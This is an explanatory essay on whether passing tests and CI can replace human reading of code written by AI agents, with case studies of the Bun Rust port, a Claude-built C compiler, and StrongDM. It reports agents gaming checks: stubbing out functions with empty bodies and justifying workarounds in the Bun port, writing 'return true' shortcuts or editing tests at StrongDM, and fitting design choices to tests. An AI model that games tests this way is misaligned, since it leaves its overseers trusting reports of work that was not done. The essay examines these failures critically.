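# Automated tests and continuous integration as substitutes for human code understanding

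## What tests check and what reading code tells you

Programmers commonly use automated tests and code review to check whether a change to a program is sound. Automated tests are small programs that run other code on chosen inputs and check whether the results are as expected. In code review, a colleague reads the change before the team accepts it. Coding agents are language models that edit files and run commands in a loop until they report that a programming task is done, and they can produce changes faster than colleagues can read them. Some developers now accept a change because its tests pass, without reading the code.

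Robert C. Martin took this position in a post on X on 23 July 2026. The post drew a lot of attention because Martin wrote *Clean Code*, a well-known book on making code easy for people to read. *Releasing AI-generated software* (Seemann, 2026) quotes his strategy, which was to "not read any of the code written by my agents", because he would lose their productivity if he did. Instead, he surrounded the agents with "extreme constraints", consisting of several kinds of tests, quality metrics, and measures of how thorough the tests were. He had "very high confidence" in code that met all of these constraints.

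*Uncle Bob Stopped Reading the Code* (Goldsmith, 2026) collects Martin's August posts, which are less absolute. He wrote that he now "barely" looked at the code. He had agents diagnose faults, fix them and audit the fixes, and he advised others to read the audits very carefully, especially the parts about work the agent had not done. He estimated that he worked five times faster, even counting the time taken by all the checks.

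In September Martin withdrew part of his July position. In a post that Fowler (2026) quotes in *Fragments*, he wrote that agents had improved so much while he was building his harness (the instructions, tools, tests and permissions around an agent) that "the need for my harness was obviated". He thought that perhaps only the most liberal harness was still worth having. He gave up the heavy constraints, but the post does not announce a return to reading code. If anything, this is a bolder view, since in July the constraints were his reason for trusting code he had not read. Fowler complains that Martin's posts contain little detail, and Martin's confidence is best taken as one experienced programmer's testimony.

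### Tests, continuous integration and review

An online shop might give 10 percent off orders over 100 euros. A unit test checks one small piece of the program, such as whether the discount function returns 108 when given 120. An integration test runs several pieces together. It might put two 60-euro items in a basket, let the basket code fetch their prices from a database, and check that the total is 108. An end-to-end test uses the whole shop as a customer would, with a script that opens the site in a browser, orders the items, pays with a dummy card and checks that the receipt shows 108. Unit tests take milliseconds, and a failure shows roughly where the fault is. End-to-end tests are slow and break easily, but they can catch a checkout page that never calls the discount function.

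A programmer who wants to change the shop's code opens a pull request, a proposal that shows which lines would change. A continuous integration (CI) service then builds the program with the change and runs the test suite, all the tests the team keeps for that program. Because the suite includes old tests, CI can catch regressions, things that worked before the change and no longer do. Teams usually set CI to block the change if a test fails.

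A reviewer reads the changed lines and approves them or asks for revisions. The reviewer may notice problems that nobody wrote a test for, such as a new discount function that duplicates one elsewhere in the shop's code, or a line that writes card numbers into a log file.

### How an agent gets to a passing test

Suppose a developer asks an agent to add the discount. The harness sends the model the request, standing instructions and a list of permitted commands. The model issues commands to read some files and then proposes an edit, which the harness applies. Next, the model issues a command to run the tests, and the harness adds their text output, perhaps "expected 108, got 120", to the model's next input. This cycle of editing and testing repeats until the tests pass and the model issues no further commands, or until it reaches a limit on time or money. Osmani's *The Factory Model* describes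 agents that work this way for hours and increasingly for days, writing tests and researching fixes.

An agent can use tests to determine both what to produce and when to stop. Bouchery (2026) relies on both uses in *I No Longer Read My Agents' Code*. His agent derives test cases from a written specification before it writes any code, then turns them into a script that queries the finished application without involving a language model. The model therefore cannot make up the script's results, though Bouchery concedes that a result is "only as good as the test".

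By the time a change reaches CI, the agent has already adjusted it until the same tests passed, so a clean CI run adds little new information unless CI includes tests that the agent did not run. Willison, a developer who writes about language models, wants agents to test their changes manually as well as write automated tests. He also warns people not to skip the manual check, saying that he quickly regretted it almost every time he did.

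### Where the expected answer comes from

A test that expects a total of 108 depends on somebody having decided that 108 is right. Testers call whatever they use to judge an output an oracle, which can be a written value, a reference program, a person or a model. In a 2015 survey, *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Earl Barr and colleagues describe the oracle problem as the difficulty of telling correct behavior from potentially incorrect behavior for a given input. Testers can check a discount with a pocket calculator, but nobody knows the right answer for a weather simulation in advance, so they use partial oracles, such as an older program's output or the expectation that the program should not crash.

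The problem gets worse when an agent writes both the code and the tests. Suppose the shop's owner says "over 100 euros" but means "100 or more". The agent charges full price on an order of exactly 100 euros and writes a test that expects full price. The test passes because it is based on the same misunderstanding as the code. *Recent Changes* (Fowler, 2026) summarizes a version of this argument by the programmer Matteo Vaccari. Vaccari wants the contract between people and agents to consist of tests that a customer can read. He would store them as data, separate from the test code, so that agents are less likely to change them unnoticed.

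Even with a perfect oracle, testing can show that a program has bugs but never that it has none, a limit the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra pointed out around 1970. A basket of ten items, each priced anywhere from one cent to 1,000 euros, has (10<sup>5</sup>)<sup>10</sup> = 10<sup>50</sup> possible combinations of prices. Trying them all at a billion tests a second would take more than 10<sup>33</sup> years. A test suite therefore always covers a small sample of the possible inputs, which someone has to choose.

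By contrast, a person who reads the line "if the total is greater than 100, subtract 10 percent" learns what it does for every total, including exactly 100 euros, which the tests may not have covered. But people misread code and overlook things, so Seemann, replying to Martin, grants that reading was never foolproof either.

### Passing, being right and being understood

Developers who call a change "verified" may mean that the code passes its tests, that it does what people wanted, or that somebody knows why it works. CI checks only whether the code passes its tests.

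Tests may not capture what people wanted the code to do. Andrew Lamb works on Apache DataFusion, an open-source engine for querying data. In *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026*, Lamb (2026) reports that he still sees plenty of AI-generated code that is "correct" yet solves the wrong problem, solves a problem nobody has, or patches a symptom without fixing the cause. A test suite can pass in all of these cases.

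Knowing why code works matters most when it breaks or needs to change. A survey of companies by the research firm Coleman Parkes found that coding agents had sped up coding and moved the main bottleneck to debugging, comprehension and maintenance, according to InfoQ's *Survey Finds AI-Generated Code Increases Debugging and Failure Rates* (2026). Coleman Parkes ran the survey for Undo, which sells tools for tracing the causes of software failures and so has an interest in that result. The computer scientist Peter Naur argued long before coding agents existed that programmers know things about a program that neither its code nor its documents fully record.

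Some developers doubt that people will need this knowledge in the form of readable code. Geoffrey Huntley, for example, argues that readability is no longer the goal. In another installment of *Fragments* (2026), Fowler points out that in Huntley's own example, a model explains a Haskell function by translating it into Python. The explanation was still code for a person to read.

### The argument for leaving code unread

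Put in order, the case for substitution runs as follows:

1. Agents write more code than people can read.
2. Tests can grow along with the code.
3. Tests capture what matters about the code.
4. So a passing test suite can replace reading.

Counts of output support fairly well the claim that agents write too much to read. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a company that had set out to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer. By April 2026, that number was 2.09 times the baseline. This overstates the growth in code if engineers also split their work into smaller pull requests. At DataFusion, open pull requests rose from about 300 in the summer to 500 by mid-October, and one account opened twelve in under three hours.

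A large volume of code takes a long time to read, but it does not make tests any better. Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Code Quality*, lists three options for a team when changes arrive faster than it can check them: build more checking capacity, slow the agents down, or accept lower quality. A team that skips the reading without strengthening its checks is in effect accepting lower quality.

The claim that tests can grow with the code should be judged by how many changes come with tests and how good those tests are. Agents have made tests easy to write, and Martin argues that high, meaningful coverage (the share of a program that its tests execute) is now within reach of "even the most casual projects". But ITPro's *Enterprises are shipping huge volumes of untested AI-generated code* reports that Tricentis, a company that sells testing tools, found that 60 percent of organizations ship untested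 code, down from 63 percent a year earlier, and that 32 percent admit to doing so knowingly. These figures describe what organizations do under pressure, and a team that insisted on tests could do better.

The case for substituting tests for human understanding depends mostly on the claim that tests capture what matters. Evidence on this claim comes from rewrites of large programs against existing test suites, comparisons between patches that pass tests and patches that maintainers accept, and benchmarks that judge an agent by tests it never saw. Osmani counts security, performance, maintainability and ease of understanding as parts of quality, along with correctness. Automated checks exist for some of these. He would still reserve people's attention for taste, intent and architecture, and he still reads code himself when he isn't comfortable relying on constraints to check it.

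Even if all three premises hold, the conclusion also assumes that reading code gave a team nothing besides error-catching. Supporters often defend this assumption by comparing agents to compilers, the programs that translate source code into machine instructions. Noqta's *Uncle Bob's AI Workflow* (2026) quotes Martin as saying that he does not review a compiler's output and sees no more reason to review an agent's. Kindel (2026) takes the same position in *No-Look Coding and the Five Stages of Grief*. He has built or upgraded five products in 120 days without seeing a line of code, and he focuses on writing the specification, designing the automated checks and trying out the running product.

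A commenter on Kindel's post correctly objected that a compiler's translation is reproducible and an agent's output is not. But agent-written code stays the same once a team has merged it, so the instructions may be a more important difference. A programming language has rules that fix what a source program should do, so people can tell when a compiler has got it wrong. An instruction like "Add a discount" leaves most of the behavior open, and the agent, as Bouchery puts it, fills every gap by guessing. The comparison with compilers becomes more accurate as the specification and tests define more of the behavior. Lamb, writing in December 2026, knew of no valuable production system that agents had built, reviewed and maintained without substantial human review.

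### How often people merge code without review

Most of the available figures come from companies that sell tools for managing or reviewing code, and they measure different things.

The most widely repeated number comes from Faros AI, which sells software for tracking engineering work and used data from its own platform. Faros' *AI Engineering Report 2026* (2026) covers 22,000 developers on 4,000 teams and reports a 31 percent rise in pull requests merged without any review. Osmani explains in *Agentic Code Review* that Faros tracked teams as they moved from low to high AI adoption. The increase is relative, so a team that used to merge 10 percent of its changes unreviewed would now merge about 13 percent unreviewed. The figure is also observational, as Ardan Labs' *AI-Generated Code Quality* (2026) cautions, and teams that adopt AI heavily may differ in workload or deadlines.

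Amplifying's *Coding Agents* examined 230 agent-written pull requests merged between 7 May and 5 June 2026, excluding very small personal projects, and found no human reviewer on 44.3 percent of them. The developer who ran the agent may still have read some of those changes before merging them. *The State of Code Review 2026* (2026), from Reviewsaur, a company that sells a review tool, analyzed 77,949 merged pull requests by people and agents. In team repositories, one in three had no approval from anyone.

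An approval is weak evidence that someone read the change. Reviewsaur found that 62 percent of approvals contained no words, and that 509 came faster than a person could have read the change.

Developers' own accounts sound more reassuring. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a November 2026 survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders by the publication LeadDev, paid for by CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review. In it, 82 percent said that developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging it, and only 11 percent said they mostly check that the code runs and passes its tests. This review can be fairly shallow, since 58 percent said they understand the intent of the code but not every detail. In a survey by Sonar, which sells code-checking software, 96 percent of engineers did not fully trust AI output but only 48 percent verified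 it, according to Engineering Leadership's *96% Engineers Don’t Fully Trust AI Output, Yet Only 48% Verify It*. *Nearly all software teams admit to shipping AI-generated code* (Cawley, 2026), also from November, reports a study which concluded that verification "has not kept pace", although teams that ship AI-written code may still have read it.

Some software teams now deliberately merge code without human review. Meta automatically merges low-risk changes after safety checks, a risk score and a review by a language model. InfoQ's *Meta Brings Code Review Auto-Approval More Mainstream with PyTorch GreenLight* (2026) describes a similar tool adopted by PyTorch, a widely used open-source machine learning library, that lets an AI reviewer approve maintainers' pull requests. CodeRabbit's chief executive, Harjot Gill, told Kerner that most of his company's low-risk changes ship without human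 review, and that engineers who ship risky changes without requesting a review lose the right to skip it until their record improves.

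## Bun and the Claude C compiler: large programs built against existing tests

The changes that companies such as CodeRabbit merge without human review are mostly small. In May 2026 Jarred Sumner merged a change of about a million lines to Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, installs packages and runs tests. Bun has 22 million downloads a month. The change replaced most of its code, which about 64 coding agents at a time had translated from the programming language Zig into Rust. The work took 11 days, far too little time for anyone to read that much code. The main evidence that the translation worked was that it passed Bun's existing tests.

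*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes the work in detail. Sumner created Bun and now works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025 and makes Claude, the model the agents used. He therefore has an interest in the project looking good, though outsiders have confirmed parts of his account.

Sumner wanted the rewrite because Bun kept having memory bugs. A program has to release each piece of memory exactly once, after its last use. If it never does, memory slowly fills up (a leak), and if it does so too early or twice, the program may crash or corrupt its data. Zig programmers have to write each release themselves, and Bun's team relied on care and code review to get this right. Rust's compiler inserts most of the cleanup itself and rejects ordinary code that uses memory after releasing it. The rewrite was partly an attempt to automatically catch mistakes that reviewers had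 been looking for. Sumner estimated that porting the 535,496 lines of Zig by hand would have taken three engineers who knew the code about a year.

### A test suite that worked for both versions

Porting a program to a new language often breaks its tests. A unit test written in Zig, for example, might call a Zig function that splits a web address into parts, and the test can't run once that function is removed. But Bun runs JavaScript, and its developers had written its test suite in TypeScript, a version of JavaScript. Each test is a script that Bun executes, and it checks results such as the contents of a file Bun writes or the error Bun reports. The same script works whether Bun is written in Zig or Rust.

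In his posts about Bun, Willison notes that its tests could act as a conformance suite, a set of tests that any implementation of the same thing should pass, whatever its code. On Debian Linux, the suite had 60,624 tests in 4,174 files, which made 1,386,826 separate checks. The macOS and Windows runs each made somewhat fewer, but still over a million.

Even with a suite like this, interpreting a failure takes judgment. One test gives Bun a configuration file with 25,000 nested tables and passes only if Bun reports an error instead of crashing. Before the merge, the Rust version failed this test because it used less memory for each level of nesting and successfully read the whole file. This was better than the behavior the test required, so always changing the code until the tests pass would have made Bun worse.

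Anthropic has since published a guide to code migrations based on this project and others. It says that most projects will not have a test suite like Bun's. For those projects, it recommends identifying the tests that depend on the program's internals and rewriting the others to run on both the old and new code. It then recommends running the suite on the old code, where it should pass, and on deliberately broken code, where it should fail.

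### Writing, reviewing and merging the port

Sumner first spent about three hours working out with Claude how to express Bun's Zig patterns in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a guide. Agents then went through the program's data structures and recorded how long each piece of memory had to last. He read over these documents himself and tried the process on three files before starting on all 1,448.

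For each file, one agent wrote the Rust version and two others reviewed it. The reviewers saw only the changed lines, without the first agent's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong. A fourth agent applied their corrections. Sumner separated the roles because he thinks a model, much like a human author, is biased toward getting its own code accepted.

The reviewers caught real bugs. In one case, the Rust code called an outside library to close a connection to another process. The library finishes closing the connection a moment later and then releases its memory, but the Rust code had already released it. The library would therefore have used memory that was no longer valid and then released it a second time. The move to Rust was meant to prevent this kind of bug, but the code compiled because Rust's compiler cannot check what a library in another language does with memory.

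At first none of the new code ran, and at one point the compiler reported about 16,000 errors. The agents worked through them, but some took "let's get all the crates to compile" (crates are Rust's units of code) as permission to replace troublesome functions with empty ones. They also wrote suspiciously long comments to justify their workarounds. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of justification, and the problem stopped within hours. Empty functions can still compile, so this fix depended on a person watching what the agents did.

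After that, the agents worked on failing tests. In the first two days of CI runs, the number of test files with failures fell from 972 to 23. Sumner merged the port on 14 May, once every test passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor. He had checked by hand that the tests were actually running and had tried some commands, and he reports that nobody skipped or deleted any tests. His statement does not cover edits to tests, and the nested-tables test presumably had to be edited. At Anthropic's public prices, the model usage up to the merge would have cost about $165,000.

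Sumner says he read "a lot" of the code side by side with the Zig original and checked that the reviewing agents were catching differences. But the change added 1,009,272 lines, more than 90,000 for each day of the project, so he can only have read a sample.

He also had an advantage over someone reviewing a million lines of new code. The agents had kept the old program's structure almost line for line, so a person who understood the Zig code could find their way around the Rust code. *Bun's problem may be developing in the open*, a blog post from the week of the merge, describes the result as a literal translation in which the Zig code remained the source of truth. According to the post, it is unsurprising that such a translation passed the tests and that the Rust was ugly.

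### What the tests missed

By July, users and developers had found 19 regressions, all of which the team has fixed. Most came from lines that look the same in both languages but behave differently.

One of them involved an assertion, a statement that a condition must be true at a certain point in the program. Developers usually compile a debug build for themselves, which contains extra checks, and a release build for users, which leaves those checks out so that the program runs faster. Bun includes a development server that updates a web page while a programmer edits its code. One line in that server both added a file to the server's record of what to reload and asserted that the file was in the expected position.

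In Zig, an assertion is an ordinary function call. The program evaluates the expression inside the brackets before making the call, so the original line added the file in every build. The agents translated the line into Rust roughly as `debug_assert!(insert_stale(file) == expected)`. In a release build, Rust removes a `debug_assert!` along with the expression inside its brackets. The server therefore never added the file in release builds, and some pages built with React, a popular user-interface library, broke after an edit, although debug builds worked correctly.

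A test could have caught this only by combining a release build, a React project with a particular setup, and an edit that made a reloaded file out of date. Evidently no test did. Two reviewing agents had also approved the line. The two versions look nearly identical, so a human comparing them would have spotted the problem only by knowing how `debug_assert!` works.

Another regression would have been much easier to spot by reading the code than by testing it. Bun keeps long file names in a shared list that grows in blocks, and in the Zig version each extra block held 2,048 names. An agent set the size to 64 and left a comment saying that this was a stand-in until a later phase of the port, but nobody replaced it. The limit on file names fell from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some large projects reached it. Bun then crashed because of an off-by-one error at the very end of the list, which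 the agents had copied from the Zig code. A test would have needed more than 270,000 file names to reach the limit.

Other regressions involved equally unusual inputs. For example, Bun crashed on text in a two-byte encoding that ended with a stray single byte, which the Zig version had ignored. In each of these cases, the old version of Bun could have served as a correct oracle, but the tests didn't include the inputs on which the two versions differed.

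### The dispute over the suite

Andrew Kelley, who created Zig, had fallen out with Bun's leadership well before the port. In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, Kelley (2026) asks why Bun had so many bugs in Zig if its test suite was good enough to validate a million lines of new code.

Part of the answer is that a port only has to be no worse than the old version. Passing a test suite that encodes years of expected behavior is good evidence of that, even if some old bugs survive. But Kelley is right about the bugs that mattered most here, the memory bugs that drove Sumner to Rust. The suite had missed all of them, so it could also miss new ones of the same kind.

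For those, the port relied on other checks. Rust's compiler rules out many memory bugs in ordinary code, but programmers can mark code as `unsafe`, which lifts some of the restrictions and leaves them responsible for avoiding those bugs. By Sumner's count, about 4 percent of the Rust lines were in unsafe blocks in July, and most of these blocks were single lines dealing with C or C++ code. Kelley also calls the new code "unreviewed", which is true of most of it only if reviews by agents don't count.

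Sumner and Kelley also disagree about fuzzing. A fuzzer feeds a program huge numbers of random or slightly altered inputs and watches for crashes, so it can find failures on inputs no tester would think of. Sumner writes that his team was already fuzzing the Zig version around the clock. Kelley says that Bun's team told him in calls that they were not fuzzing anything. Both accounts could be true if they describe different periods.

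In May, Sumner was confident enough to commit to the Rust version but not to release it. By July, his team had completed 11 rounds of security review with Claude since the merge and fixed the problems they found. It had also set up fuzzers for all of Bun's parsers, the parts that read files in formats such as JavaScript and CSS. After 100 billion runs, the fuzzers had led to about 15 pull requests, which people reviewed. A changelog entry for 16 May, *Security hardening and resolver cleanup* (2026), lists 36 reachable security issues fixed two days after the merge. The test suite had passed without revealing these issues, some of which may also have been in the Zig version.

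The Rust version also fixed 128 reproducible bugs in the last Zig release. When Sumner had each version build the same small project 2,000 times in a row, memory use reached 6,745 MB in the Zig version and leveled off at 609 MB in the Rust version. Prisma, a database company that uses Bun, found that a script that made the Zig version leak until its container ran out of memory kept memory use flat at about 118 MB in the Rust version. A pool of database connections that used to lock up after a pause also recovered.

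Kelley objects that Rust gets too much credit for other improvements, since the team could have achieved the small gain in speed and much of the reduction in file size without leaving Zig. He may well be right, but his objection concerns whether the rewrite was worth doing, not whether the test suite justified merging it. The regressions and the later security work suggest that passing the suite was enough reason to start testing the new version seriously, but not to release it.

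### The Rust version since July

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, runs on Bun and switched to Bun's Rust version on 17 June. Sumner wrote that apart from a slightly faster start, "barely anyone noticed". In July, Willison found the names of 563 Rust source files in the copy of Claude Code on his computer, which convinced him that the new version was running on a very large number of machines.

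The general release took longer. Sumner had announced it for 7 July and then postponed it repeatedly. Piirainen, a frustrated long-time user, wrote *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good* in August. He counted over 5,000 open pull requests and reported that in one month a bot had made 15,800 commits (saved changes) to Bun's code and Sumner had made 790. He worried that nobody had prepared for the "long tail of issues" from the rewrite.

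Version 1.4, the first stable release in Rust, came out on 20 August. It fixed over 2,900 issues that had accumulated since version 1.3, according to Sumner and colleagues (2026) in *Bun 1.4*. It also passed 1,517 more tests from the suite of Node.js, the older and more widely used program that Bun is supposed to be able to replace. Two weeks later, version 1.4.1 fixed another 202 issues (Sumner, 2026, *Bun v1.4.1*). The issue totals mix old bugs, new ones and missing features, so they are a poor measure of how many faults the port introduced.

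The upgrade seems to have been fairly ordinary for users. エンジニアノート's *Bun 1.3→1.4 移行ログ* (2026), a Japanese programmer's migration log from November, describes four problems, including a missing function and stricter rules for configuration files, all of which were easy to fix in the programmer's own code. Allam (2026), in *The Bun runtime, now even bunnier*, reports that Trigger.dev, which runs background jobs for other companies, dropped Node.js from its Bun containers in October and now runs everything in them on Bun 1.4.4.

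The Hacker News' *Brotli Decoder Flaw Behind Node.js RCE Also Affects Bun, Python* (2026) reports that a serious security flaw also affected Bun that month, along with Node.js and several Python packages. The flaw was in a decompression library that they share, so the port did not cause it. Piirainen had called the rewrite the most closely watched test of whether agents can take over a production program. More than six months after the merge, Bun is in wide use and the translation has caused no known disaster.

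### A C compiler written from scratch

Three months before the Bun port, Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had 16 agents write a C compiler without any old code to translate. Carlini reports in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* that they produced 100,000 lines of Rust in two weeks, over nearly 2,000 sessions, at a cost of just under $20,000. The agents used Claude Opus 4.6 and had no internet access. Their compiler could build the Linux kernel for three types of processor, as well as the database SQLite and the video game Doom.

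Each agent ran in a loop. It picked a task, claimed it by writing a small file so that no other agent would take it, made its changes, and started again with an empty memory. Carlini spent most of his effort on the tests because the agents would write whatever code passed them. If a test accepted wrong behavior, the agents would work toward that behavior, and nobody would be there to notice.

C compilers have more existing tests than most software. GCC, the standard free compiler, has a collection called the torture tests, small programs that have tended to break compilers in the past. The agents' compiler passed 99 percent of these, and did about as well on most other compiler test suites. While many tests were still failing, 16 agents could easily work in parallel, each on a different failure.

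Compiling Linux was harder to divide among the agents. They all hit the same bug, fixed it in their own way and overwrote one another's changes. When the finished kernel didn't work, nothing showed which of its thousands of source files the new compiler had compiled incorrectly.

Carlini solved this by using GCC as a reference. Compilers translate each source file into machine code separately, and the results are joined later, so one kernel can combine the output of two compilers. His harness compiled most of the files, chosen at random, with GCC, which he trusted, and the rest with the new compiler. If the kernel worked, the new compiler had handled its files correctly. If it failed, the fault was somewhere in those files, and the harness could narrow it down by compiling some of them with GCC instead.

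Suppose the new compiler compiled 100 of the files and got exactly one wrong. Giving 50 of them to GCC and trying the kernel again shows which half contains the bad file, and repeating this finds it in about seven rounds. Each agent had a different random selection of files, so they ran into different bugs and could work in parallel again. Some faults appeared only when the new compiler compiled both files in a particular pair, and finding these also required searching through combinations of files.

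For this use, GCC only had to be reliable enough that any failure could be attributed to the other compiler. Nobody had to compare the two compilers' machine code, which can differ in many harmless ways.

### What stayed broken

Near the end of the project, new features frequently broke old ones. Carlini then added a CI pipeline with stricter rules, so that agents could no longer submit changes that broke working code. He doesn't explain why the trouble came so late, but a likely reason is that each agent started without any memory of earlier work, and by default its quick test run covered only 1 or 10 percent of the tests. Early on there was little to break, but by the end almost everything worked, and a fix for one program could easily break another that the agent had not tried.

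CI limited the damage but didn't make the compiler easier to improve. Carlini tried hard to remove the remaining limitations and largely failed, because new features and fixes kept breaking features that had worked. He concluded that the project had nearly reached the limits of the model, which is now several versions old.

Tests for correct output do not detect some of the compiler's remaining faults. Even with all its optimizations on, it produced slower programs than GCC does with all optimizations off. Starting Linux on ordinary PC processors requires a small piece of 16-bit code. The compiler's version was over 60 kilobytes, above Linux's limit of 32, so it called GCC to produce that part. Its own assembler and linker, the tools that turn a compiler's output into a finished program, were still buggy, and Carlini used GCC's for his demonstration.

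Chris Lattner, who created the widely used compiler framework LLVM, read the code and its history and was impressed overall (Lattner 2026, *The Claude C Compiler*). He found a sensible structure and good design documents, and compared the result to a "competent textbook implementation" by a strong team of undergraduates, but saw nothing new in it. He thought several design choices were made to pass the tests, where a human programmer would have built something more general. He therefore predicted that the compiler would do poorly on programs unlike those in its tests, and the bugs users had reported seemed to support this.

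The 99 percent pass rate did not reveal this problem, since the agents had been working to raise that rate. Lattner found it by reading the code. The problem he criticized is milder than the one in SpecBench, a benchmark with hidden tests, where a compiler had memorized its test answers. The Claude compiler, by contrast, compiled large programs that it had not been written around, such as PostgreSQL.

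Carlini warns that with autonomous agents "it is easy to see tests pass and assume the job is done", when it rarely is. He used to break into companies' software for a living, to find weaknesses before criminals did, and he worries about programmers releasing software they have never personally checked. He says the experiment left him excited and uneasy.

### What both projects could rely on

Both teams started with a mature test suite and a trusted program that did the same job. Other people had spent years deciding what the right results were, and the agents had to match those results. Bun's agents had the easier task, because they could also read the old program and copy its design. The compiler's agents had to create their own design, which drew most of Lattner's criticism.

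A reference program can partly make up for a missing test suite. Anthropic's guide describes how Mike Krieger, who co-leads one of the company's product groups, ported an internal tool from Python to TypeScript. He ran seven realistic scenarios on both versions and treated every difference in output as a bug. Claude then wrote a broader set of tests and ran them four nights in a row, fixing what failed. These runs turned up small annoyances that the seven scenarios had missed.

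For difficult programs, the Bun team now uses both conformance tests and real projects. In October it added a type checker, a tool that finds certain mistakes in TypeScript code before the code runs. The checker was again a port of an existing program, and it passed all 51,210 of the official conformance tests. Sumner (2026), in *Bun v1.4.3*, writes that for a program this complex "conformance tests aren't enough". His team also took 72 popular open-source projects, deliberately misconfigured them, and required the new checker to report the same errors as the original, at the same line and column. Official tests tend to cover cases the language's designers thought of, while misconfigured projects, such as those with half their files missing, are more like what users actually have.

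Most new software has no such reference. For the online shop's discount, no older shop already gives the right total for every basket, and nobody has written 60,000 tests. Willison quotes the programmer Paul Dix, who thinks that people who dismiss the Bun port because it had an oracle underestimate it. Dix thinks agents can produce highly complex software for anyone who can build a system to verify it and give proper direction. That is a fair reading of both projects, but the developer of a new program must still decide what the verification system should accept, which is the hard part. Gergely Orosz, in *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, adds that repeating the port would also take a motivated engineer who knows the code very well.

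As Bun gains new features, less of it can be checked against the Zig version. Version 1.4.1 added a way to pause incoming messages on a WebSocket, a type of two-way network connection. Neither the Zig version nor the browser standard has this feature, so Bun's developers or their agents have to supply the expected results for its tests.

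## StrongDM and HumanLayer: two companies that stopped reading their code

In July 2025, two companies set out to build software whose code nobody would read. Neither had an old program to check the new one against, as Bun did. StrongDM, which sells software for controlling who can use a company's systems, designed elaborate checks to replace reading, and a member of its team was still recommending the approach in May 2026. HumanLayer, which sells tools for working with coding agents, abandoned the approach within months, threw its code away and started again.

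StrongDM's AI team consisted of Jay Taylor, Navan Chauhan and Justin McCarthy, the company's co-founder and chief technology officer. In *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*, McCarthy (2026) gives the team's two rules, which forbid people to write code or to review it. Agents left alone on long tasks used to accumulate errors until the program collapsed. The team's approach began with a hunch that, after an October 2024 update to Claude, agents had begun to accumulate correct work instead. McCarthy also says that teams spending less than $1,000 a day per engineer on model usage have room for improvement.

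StrongDM says on its blog that people still define what the system should do, the situations it has to handle and the constraints that matter, while agents do the rest.

### Why ordinary tests failed

The agents did not get far until the team added tests, and then the agents took shortcuts. McCarthy's example is `return true`. Suppose a function decides whether an employee may open a file, and its only test checks that Dana in finance can open the payroll spreadsheet. A function containing only `return true` passes this test but lets anyone open any file. A second test, checking that an employee without permission can't open the spreadsheet, would catch the problem. But an agent that can read both tests can write code that handles only those two people, and an agent that can edit the tests can change them so that its code passes.

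StrongDM also had trouble writing down expected results. Much of its software contains language models, which can reply differently to the same request each time, so a test that expects one exact reply would fail on other good replies.

### Scenarios, satisfaction scores and copies of Slack

The team replaced most of this testing with what it calls scenarios. Each one describes something a user does from start to finish and the expected result. The team often stores scenarios outside the code base, where the coding agents can't see or rewrite them. McCarthy compares them to the data researchers hold back from a model's training so they can check whether it has learned something general or only memorized its examples.

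Another model then looks at what happened in each run of a scenario and judges whether the user would probably be satisfied. The satisfaction score is the fraction of all runs, across all scenarios, that this model accepts.

StrongDM's software works with other companies' services, so the team also needed somewhere to run the scenarios. Okta, which manages employees' logins, and Slack, the workplace chat service, limit how many requests a customer can send and might treat many fake users as abuse. So the team had agents build working copies of Okta, Slack, Jira and Google's Docs, Drive and Sheets. The team can run thousands of scenarios an hour on these copies and try out failures that would be dangerous on the real services.

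Willison (2026), in *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software*, describes a demonstration he saw in October 2025, when the team was three months old. As he understood it, the agents built each copy from the service's public documentation. Taylor later added that they also used popular client libraries, the ready-made code that other programs use to connect to services like Slack, and aimed for a copy that worked with all of those libraries. The copies therefore had an outside standard to meet, similar to Bun's test suite, while the permissions software that StrongDM was testing on them had only the scenarios.

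### One scenario, with invented numbers

This scenario and all its numbers are invented. Dana moves from finance to sales. She should lose access to the payroll spreadsheet, gain access to the sales folder and get a Slack message about both. A run might go like this:

1. The harness starts the copies of Okta, Slack, Drive and Sheets and fills them with 300 made-up employees.
2. A simulated manager changes Dana's department in Okta.
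3. The software notices the change, updates her permissions and sends the message.
4. An agent playing Dana opens the sales folder, tries the payroll spreadsheet and asks in Slack about anything unclear.
5. The judging model reads the record of the run and accepts or rejects it.

The harness does this 200 times with different names, departments and timing, and the judge accepts 188 runs, or 94 percent. In two other scenarios it accepts 198 and 184 runs out of 200. The satisfaction score is (188 + 198 + 184) / 600 = 95 percent.

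This number gives every failure the same weight. Of the 12 rejected runs in Dana's scenario, ten might have been rejected for a confusing message and two because she could still open the payroll spreadsheet. A company that sells security software would have to look at those two separately, however good the average was.

Rare failures can also stay hidden. If the software failed in one run out of 1,000, there would still be about a 5 percent chance of seeing no failures in 3,000 independent runs, since 0.999<sup>3000</sup> ≈ 0.05. Running thousands of scenarios an hour helps a lot, but only with situations that a person or model included.

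The judge can also be wrong. Suppose that in eight of the accepted runs, the software wrote "Your access has been updated" but left the payroll spreadsheet open to Dana, and the judge relied on the message alone. The software actually succeeded in 180 runs, or 90 percent, but the team still sees 94 percent.

### When the builder and the judge make the same mistake

Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* raises this problem more generally. At StrongDM, the same kind of technology writes the code and checks whether it works, so the check may miss the same errors, just as an agent that misread the online shop's discount rule would repeat the mistake in its test. A human tester would bring different assumptions.

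Suppose the coding agent gets 10 percent of cases wrong. A judge that misses one fault in ten, regardless of how the fault arose, lets through errors in 1 percent of all cases. If the faults come from a misunderstanding that the judge shares, it might miss nine in ten and let through 9 percent. More runs would not help, because the judge would make the same mistake each time.

Hiding a scenario from the agent keeps it from writing code for that one case or weakening the check, but doesn't correct a wrong assumption shared by the coding model and the judging model. Suppose both models assume that people who change departments keep access to files they created, while the customer wants that access to end. The agent builds the wrong thing and the judge approves it, even though the scenario was hidden.

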